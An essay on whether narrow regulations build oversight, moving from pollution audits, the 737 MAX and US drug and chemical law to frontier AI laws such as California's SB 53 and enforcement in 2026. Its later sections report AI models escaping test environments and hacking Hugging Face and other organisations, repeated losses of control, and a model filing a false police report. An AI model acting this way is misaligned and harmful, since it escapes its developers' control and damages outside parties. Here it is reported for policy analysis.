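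The low price of audits suggests why. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably inventing readings instead of taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test different auditing rules in an experiment with 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly put about half the plants under the new rules. Researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate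 quarter 35,000.

The engineers also checked some plants under the old system, where 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from a different set of auditors.

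Plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study. Pollution fell most at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so we don't know which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, higher pay would achieve little without checks, because an auditor could keep the extra money and still sell the plant a favourable report.

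In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state. It later installed devices that continuously measure smoke from factory chimneys, and used their readings to run a market in pollution permits in the city of Surat. In a randomised trial, plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than plants outside it.

The 1996 rule helped this progress by creating certified auditors and a standard report that the reformers could use. But it had produced unreliable data for 13 years before the regulator asked researchers for help in 2009. A limited rule can make an agency seem better able to find risks than it is, and in Gujarat it took independent measurements to show how bad the data was.

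### Rules that make plants plan

A rule can also build capacity inside the regulated firm. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to track their use of toxic chemicals and draw up plans for reducing it, but didn't require them to carry out the plans.

A firm may be missing chances to save money by using fewer chemicals, because looking for them costs money too. Suppose that a study of a factory's solvents costs $10,000 and has a 30% chance of finding a change worth $30,000. The expected gain is only $9,000, so the firm doesn't commission the study. If the law makes 100 such firms do the study, about 30 will find a change worth making, and will make it without further pressure. The firms lose $1,000 each on average, but the public gets less pollution.

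Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 factories in states with and without rules that require planning. Factories that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the project that funded the work, put the difference in releases at 30%. A separate study of state programmes, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution.

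One reason to be cautious about the 30% is that, as Speir points out, the states with planning rules already had lower releases before the rules took effect. Speir thinks this undermines the claim that the rules caused the decline. The lower starting point suggests that these states differed in ways that could also have affected later releases, though it doesn't by itself invalidate a comparison of changes.

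The other problem is that factories report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount. Stavins and Miller describe a factory that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because its use of the second has dropped just below the threshold. Its reported releases have fallen by about half, but its real releases may have fallen by as little as 0.5%. In Massachusetts, which had a planning rule, this effect could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline. Factories in every state faced reporting thresholds, so the comparison between states is misleading only if planning made factories more likely to drop below them, which is plausible because the plans were meant to reduce the use of these chemicals.

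Planning also has limits even where it works. Coglianese and Nash note that firms without a strong incentive may plan only as a formality, and that the largest improvements usually need expensive new equipment. Speir cites research on 14 pulp mills, where the biggest gains over time came from tighter government standards. Planning rules are therefore more useful for finding cheap improvements than for replacing stricter rules.

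### When the company checks itself

An agency can also lose capacity. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its checking, because it lacks the engineers to examine every part of a new airliner. Under a system it adopted in 2005, the manufacturer selects and manages the employees who check its aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

In March 2017, the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

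Boeing employees had some of the missing information. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee found several cases in which employees who represented the FAA did not pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. In some of these cases, an employee raised a concern within the company in 2016, but the FAA did not hear of it and Boeing did not change the design enough. Like Gujarat's auditors, the employees who represented the FAA depended on the company they were supposed to check.

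Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed FAA regulations. The committee took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate, because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which covers only one aircraft. Flying became much safer over the previous two decades while the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees, so delegation doesn't always end badly. FAA engineers might also have missed the flaw, since they would have known the software less well than its designers. The case is stronger evidence that delegation can keep a regulator from learning what insiders know than that government staff would have done every check better.

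*Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen* (2020) presents a bipartisan bill to address the report's recommendations. The law Congress passed that December requires the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers choose to work on the agency's behalf. It also forbids supervisors to interfere with that work, which gives the employees some of the legal protection they had lacked.

### Drugs and industrial chemicals

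Experiments last a few years, but a legislature may take decades to replace a weak law. American drug and chemical law both began with limited rules, and their histories suggest what helps such rules expand.

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 followed newspaper and magazine campaigns against quack medicines and dirty food. It banned false labels and made manufacturers disclose certain ingredients, such as alcohol and opium. A company could still sell a dangerous drug with an honest label. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims to cure disease. Congress banned such claims the next year, but the government had to prove that the seller intended to defraud.

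By enforcing the law, officials learned which harmful products it didn't cover. In 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a replacement law and assembled an exhibition, which became known as the Chamber of Horrors, of harmful products that were legal to sell. The proposal was still stuck in Congress in 1937 when a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous liquid and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the medicine only because its label was false, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't. The agency sent out nearly all its inspectors to track down the remaining bottles. In 1938 Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

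That law mattered in 1960, when a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children around the world, but very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also ended a provision that had let companies start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object in time.

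The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covered far more products but gave the EPA weaker powers over them. It let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without a safety review. To make a company test one of them, the EPA first had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment, and then write a regulation. The EPA often couldn't show that a chemical might be dangerous without the test results it was trying to get. In three decades it required tests of only about 200 existing chemicals.

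The EPA's best-known attempt to use the law was its 1989 ban on most products containing asbestos, which took ten years to prepare. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the EPA had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome adequate option. The agency then largely stopped trying to ban existing chemicals under the law. In 2016, Congress removed the "least burdensome" standard, made it easier for the EPA to order chemical testing, and required it to review chemicals already in use.

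| | Drug law after 1938 | Chemical law, 1976 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Before a company sells a new product | It must submit evidence of safety | It must notify the EPA, but need not run safety tests |
| If safety data is missing | The FDA can keep a new drug off the market | The EPA must justify a demand for tests of an existing chemical |
| How the harm appears | Often soon after use, in people known to have taken the drug | Often decades later, with many possible causes |

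The burden of proof probably made the biggest difference. When a company needs permission to sell a drug, it has to pay for the evidence, and the agency's staff learn more about the risks from each application. An agency that has to prove danger first spends years defending a single decision. The EPA had capable scientists too, so expertise alone was not enough. A new AI oversight body would face the same difficulty if it had to prove a danger before it could demand records.

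The courts and the timing of crises also mattered. A 1991 court ruling weakened chemical law for 25 years, and no sudden disaster pushed Congress to repair it. Asbestos has killed far more Americans than Elixir Sulfanilamide did, but its victims usually fall ill decades after they breathe it in.

The two histories are also more alike than they first appear. The 1906 drug law put the burden of proof on the government, and Congress took 32 years to replace it, compared with 40 years for the chemical law. The weak chemical law also did not stop several American states and the European Union from passing stricter rules. By the 2010s, many chemical companies supported a stronger federal law, partly because they preferred one national standard to different rules in each state.

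### Did the first law cause the second?

When a stronger law follows a weak one, the weak one didn't necessarily cause it. Both could have come from the same public concern, or a disaster could have led to the second law even if the first had never passed. We are also more likely to remember weak laws that were later strengthened than those that stayed weak or disappeared.

Britain had no official safety review for most new medicines when thalidomide went on sale there in 1958. After the disaster, the government set up a committee to review new drugs in 1963, and Parliament passed a full licensing law in 1968. A country could therefore get strong drug regulation without first having a law like the American one of 1938, though many more children were harmed in Britain than in the United States.

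We can be more confident about specific cases where someone used a power or resource that the first law provided. FDA inspectors used the 1906 law to seize the elixir, and Kelsey used the 1938 law to hold back thalidomide. In both cases, officials prevented harm that they could not have prevented without the earlier law.

The link to the 1962 law is weaker. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices, and the resulting bill was in trouble until newspapers reported on thalidomide in July 1962. The FDA's work gave reporters an American heroine to write about, but the birth defects that alarmed the public had mostly happened in countries where no agency had stopped the drug.

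## What do frontier AI rules cover, and what do supporters and critics expect of them?

The first laws on the most capable AI models give officials much less power than drug law gave Frances Kelsey. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's permission to release a model. It mainly has to publish a plan for managing the worst dangers, follow it, and report serious accidents.

Frontier AI rules are laws or official codes that apply only to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had each enacted one, and the European Union had imposed similar duties through its AI Act.

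### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

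The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

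A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces these risks, and review it every year. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company.

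All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can be liable for breaking its own framework as well as for failing to publish one. That gives the framework some legal force but also gives a company a reason to promise little in it.

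### New York, Illinois and the EU

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The original act was rather different from California's law, but the amendment of March 2026 brought it close, according to IAPP. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which also closely mirrors the California law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

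The EU's AI Act reaches further. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", usually those trained with at least 10^25 operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattacks. A voluntary Code of Practice details how to do this.

The table draws mainly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares state, European and industry rules up to June 2026.

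| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Nearly the same | 10^25 operations, or designation by the EU's AI Office |
| Harms that count | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | Also smaller harms, including to rights, infrastructure and the environment |
| Usual time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
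| Outside evaluation | Optional | Optional | Compulsory | In the voluntary code, with exceptions |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Not in this act | Yes | Yes, mostly through a separate directive |

The tenfold difference in computing thresholds greatly affects how many models the rules cover. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. The real numbers are probably higher, since companies seldom publish how much computing they use.

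New York has an oversight office within its financial regulator and can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Enforcement is nearly identical in the three states, according to *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, by the policy-tracking firm MultiState. In the EU, developers report to the AI Office, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $300 million, equal to California's maximum fines for 300 separate violations.

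The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, compared the three state laws in October 2026. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports compulsory transparency as a starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. It also praises the laws for holding developers to their safety commitments.

Illinois goes beyond transparency because its auditors can check whether a company's account is true. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work like financial accountants. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that much will depend on who chooses and pays the AI auditors.

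### The White House agreement

The federal government has no comparable law. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary process for companies to give officials access to models before release. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. The companies also promised outside assessments, and independent board-level committees to review reports on the controls. The administration announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

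These promises go further than California's law on outside assessment, because the law only requires companies to disclose whether they used outside assessors. A large developer could make some of the promises enforceable by copying them into its California framework, because the state could then fine it for breaking them.

The agreement could still weaken demand for a law. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes reduced support for strict rules most when a whole industry joined, and this agreement includes most of the best-known American developers. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the agreement a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

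### What the rules leave out

The state laws leave out firms that build capable models cheaply. China's DeepSeek reportedly spent only $6 million on R1, a model that alarmed many American legislators in January 2025. An earlier version of New York's law had a lower cost threshold for models trained on the outputs of larger ones, but the legislature dropped it. The EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year, starting by January 2027.

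California is also more lenient with frontier developers that have less than $500 million in revenue. They must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the act's penalties apply only to larger developers.

Many hazards fall outside the state laws too. If a chatbot gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice, the total harm could be enormous, but it would not come from a single incident or involve any of California's three kinds of catastrophe. The same is true of biased hiring software. Other laws may cover these harms, so the gap matters most if people assume that the frontier law covers them.

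California's rules only partly cover a company's internal use of its models. A company can use a powerful model for its own research long before it sells access, but the state requires a public report only when the company makes the model available to others, so the public may learn nothing about the model until then. The state receives a confidential summary, usually every three months, but the company can propose a different schedule, and the summary may leave out what an expert would most want to see.

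The most serious gap for learning about new dangers is in the coverage of near misses. In California, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The definition does include one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

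Suppose a model escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's computers, causing $2 million of damage but injuring nobody. The developer would not have to report the break-in as a critical safety incident unless the model had also deceived it in this way. The EU's rules, by contrast, require developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody gets hurt. Models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026).

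Reporting an incident doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. If a company deletes the records of what a model did, officials may have no way to check its report.

The reports may also reach too few people. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, although from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary each year. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Keshav Narayan (2026) proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would let a small state learn from incidents without building its own reporting system.

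### How one rule can forbid other scrutiny

A narrow rule can also reduce scrutiny directly, by blocking other legal ways of holding a company to account. In the United States, a valid federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Preemption can block state regulations and also lawsuits, which are an important form of scrutiny because they can force a company to hand over internal documents.

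Two Supreme Court cases show how much depends on what Congress wrote. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter that the FDA had approved after a detailed review had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. Congress had barred states from setting medical device requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held that Riegel's claims about the device's safety would impose such requirements, so the claims could not go ahead.

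The FDA had also approved the drug in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug in a particularly risky way. She argued that the label should have given a stronger warning. Congress had not written a similar clause for prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA permission. The Court let her award stand. It noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that lawsuits can uncover dangers the agency doesn't know about.

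So official approval did not by itself rule out a lawsuit. A federal AI law could allow or block state lawsuits, depending on its wording. If Congress combined a disclosure rule with a clause like the one in *Riegel*, the loss of scrutiny could be worse than it was for medical devices. The FDA had examined the catheter in that case, but people harmed in an AI accident might be unable to sue even if no official had tested the model.

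A compliance defence lets a company avoid liability by showing that it followed a rule or standard, as Ohio allows for some data breaches. Without a law that creates this defence, American courts generally treat compliance as evidence that a company took care, but not as proof.

SB 53 contains no general defence of this kind. Its duties add to those in other laws, and it leaves existing legal remedies in place. But it does stop cities and counties from enforcing rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically govern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The state can also let a company meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, even if the company then reports nothing to California.

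#### Where federal preemption stands

Congress has so far passed no law overriding the state frontier laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, a defeat the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called a "dramatic collapse". That December, Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states with burdensome ones.

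The most detailed proposal came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also set federal duties for frontier developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these duties with the state rules. Whether such a law reduced scrutiny would depend on how its duties compared with the state rules it replaced, and on what states would otherwise have done in those three years.

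The main argument for preemption is that many different state laws are costly and confusing. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law will help consumers and industry only if it replaces these state laws. The argument is weaker for frontier rules than for AI laws in general, because the three states have deliberately kept their definitions and duties similar. OpenAI has endorsed their common approach as the basis for a national standard.

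Londono points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the Congress elected in November 2026 want stricter AI rules, but any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. The privacy group EPIC contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested each federal attempt to do so since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

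### A false sense of security?

Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53, is still the most prominent warning that narrow AI rules could give the public a false sense of security. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and imposed duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

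A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. If limited coverage gives people a false sense of security, SB 53 could do so too. One possible defence of Newsom's choice is that SB 53, which makes companies publish their plans, gives the public less reason to assume that AI is safe than a law that makes companies prevent disasters would.

The legislature also acknowledged the limits of SB 53, writing in its findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation might then be necessary. This disclosure resembles the remedy tested in the nudge experiments, but participants there read about the nudge's limits just before they answered, while few voters will read a law's findings.

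### A way to gather evidence

Ziosi and colleagues make the strongest case that a narrow AI law can build vigilance. They write that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, but people may suffer serious harm while governments wait for better evidence. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. Companies design their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims.

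The act provides more clearly for the first half of that plan than for the second. The Office of Emergency Services receives information without having to prove that a model is dangerous; a similar requirement held back American chemical regulation for 40 years. But SB 53 does not let the office inspect models or order tests, so the office may struggle to tell a careful assessment from a superficial one. Ziosi and colleagues regard the act as a first step, and recognise that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

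*How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, weighs the same hope against "regulation fatigue", the feeling that existing rules are enough. Its author wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and thinks weak rules will do little to prevent extinction directly. The author values them mostly because they could help governments monitor developers and reveal frightening behaviour in time to prompt stronger action. For example, whistleblower protection might expose a danger that a company would rather hide.

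The essay describes the evidence on whether weak laws lead to strong ones as inconclusive, and presents the time campaigners spend on weak laws as a greater concern. But an organisation that spends a day endorsing SB 53 takes no time away from a stronger bill if none is before the legislature. The essay therefore supports weak rules but favours campaigning for strong ones.

### Entrenched mistakes and lost innovation

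The computing threshold shows how an early choice can become entrenched. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and most state bills have copied it. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states still use the number to help determine which companies they regulate. The threshold will become a worse guide to danger if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

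Disclosure could also become a substitute for safety. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement with them. The principles come from one framework, so a low score doesn't prove that the law will fail, but it does raise the question of whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. The forum essay warns that companies may write weak frameworks to avoid binding themselves.

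California's SB 53, the first of the three laws, seems to have limited New York's law but given Illinois a base to build on. New York weakened its act to match California's, dropping whistleblower protections and compulsory outside evaluation. Illinois started from the same model but made independent audits compulsory, a requirement California's legislature had removed from SB 53 before passing it. California's influence doesn't explain all of this, since industry opposition also shaped New York's law and might have done so anyway.

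Other critics worry that the rules will do too much. Reason quotes policy analysts who fear that, because so many AI companies are based in California, a law passed there will become the national standard and restrict innovation in states that never voted for it. This is a stronger objection to broad AI laws than to SB 53, which requires large companies to do much that they were already doing voluntarily. The burden could grow if legislators lower the thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition of the frontier would impose unnecessary regulation on fairly harmless models.

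Some critics think the rules are too narrow. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it at the companies that build frontier models. A hospital, for example, may know far more than a model's developer about how a wrong answer could harm a patient. If legislators make only the developer responsible, they may neglect the organisation best placed to notice that danger.

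## What happened to scrutiny of AI companies after California's first frontier AI law?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and faced its first serious test that July. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of experimental models when they escaped their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed in November. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

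OpenAI made the break-in public that month, and by the end of November the state had sued the company and published plans for much stricter rules. Scrutiny of AI companies clearly increased after SB 53 became law, but the law may not have caused the increase.

### Why California didn't require a report

California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had lost control of its models, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt.

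Whether the law's clause on deception applies is more arguable, because the models did get around OpenAI's controls. But the clause covers only models that deceive their developer to get around controls, and the state evidently didn't think the attack qualified.

Herbosch (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same attack was reportable under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI disclosed it to the EU's AI Office. So California's gap came from how its legislators defined an incident, not from any difficulty in writing a rule that covers near misses. The European rule has gaps too, and Herbosch warns that it may not cover future incidents.

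In its public statement, OpenAI disclosed to everyone some of the information that would have been in a report to one confidential state office. But OpenAI chose what to include, and it could hardly have kept the attack secret because Hugging Face already knew about it. A company would have less reason to disclose a break-in by its models if no one else had noticed it.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Newsom should have signed Wiener's stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Outside auditors under that bill might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment. The bill's shutdown requirement probably wouldn't have helped much, because a company can't shut down an attack it hasn't noticed.

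### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to set stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development and to make companies monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

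OpenAI was already adopting such measures. It said that better security for its own training and testing had taken "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that smaller competitors may find the costs of such measures harder to absorb. If OpenAI made its request for that reason, the request was an example of policy feedback.

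But if the amendments kept SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, OpenAI's smallest competitors would stay exempt from most of the duties, and the request would do little to hold them back. OpenAI also had a simpler motive for the request. It needed to show regulators and investors that it took the July attack seriously.

### Two laws on auditors and an executive order

In 2026, Newsom also signed two laws on AI auditors, which *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to assess AI models. Companies don't have to use them, but if a company does and is later sued over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability. The audit therefore has some legal value, but it doesn't give the company a compliance defence like the one Ohio allows for data breaches. The state has until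 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for approving auditors. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI to join a state register and meet standards of independence.

The July attack can't be the main reason for these laws, because AB 1405 predates it. The bill was due for a hearing on 1 July 2025, a year before the attack and almost three months before Newsom signed SB 53, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The attack may still have made the bill easier to pass.

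The two laws are better evidence against crowding out. If legislators had thought SB 53 dealt with AI safety, they would have had little reason to pass two more laws on the subject within a year. But neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so the laws don't show that legislators wanted much stricter regulation.

On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that told state agencies to implement the auditor laws faster and to recommend stronger ones within two months. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) reports that he wanted advice on how to require outside evaluations, independent checks of companies' safety frameworks, and a "kill switch" for emergencies. He also asked how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which would close the gap the Hugging Face attack had exposed. Some of these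 measures had been in SB 1047.

In the weeks before the order, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could "kill all humans", and the company's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. Newsom was also likely to run for president in 2028, which gave him a further reason to respond to public alarm.

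### The attorney general's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was watching OpenAI before SB 53 existed. In September 2025 he and his counterpart in Delaware wrote to the company's board about reports of how its products interacted with children, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). They were also reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan. Bonta approved the plan that year in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

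In early September 2026, news emerged that Bonta was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 2 October Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information.

Bonta sued on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint cites two grounds, both in general laws that are much older than frontier AI:

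- The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.
- The law of public nuisance lets officials act against something that harms or endangers the community at large.

Bonta might have been able to sue under SB 53 as well. The state says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and SB 53 lets him seek penalties when a large developer breaks its published framework. He hasn't explained why he didn't. OpenAI's framework may have been too vague to break, a problem critics of SB 53 had feared, or the older laws may have offered a stronger case.

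SB 53 doesn't seem to have supplied the main evidence either. The complaint's opening pages rely on OpenAI's public statements and what it told investigators, and don't mention SB 53 or any report made under it. The law could still have helped indirectly, because some of the assurances the state calls misleading may come from documents SB 53 required OpenAI to publish. The Unfair Competition Law also lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could come up later in the case.

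OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Officials learned this by investigating, and they say OpenAI refused to give them details of every incident. They also say it answered the subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A duty to report every serious loss of control would have given the state much of this information as the incidents happened.

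No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

Another lawsuit supports the claim that the problem goes beyond OpenAI. Four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX four days earlier, also under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several companies, including one in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits could not have sued under SB 53, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

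### The November recommendations

Two days after Bonta sued, the state published the recommendations that Newsom had ordered. As set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would change SB 53's approach considerably:

| | SB 53 | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets safety standards | Each company, in its own framework | The state sets minimum standards for all AI companies |
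| Independent testing | Optional | Compulsory during training, development and release |
| Incident reports | Mostly limited to cases of death, injury or catastrophe | A wider range of incidents |
| Emergency shutdown | No provision | Companies must have a tested plan, and the state can order a shutdown |
| AI that designs its own successors | No specific limit | The state can cap its development and use |

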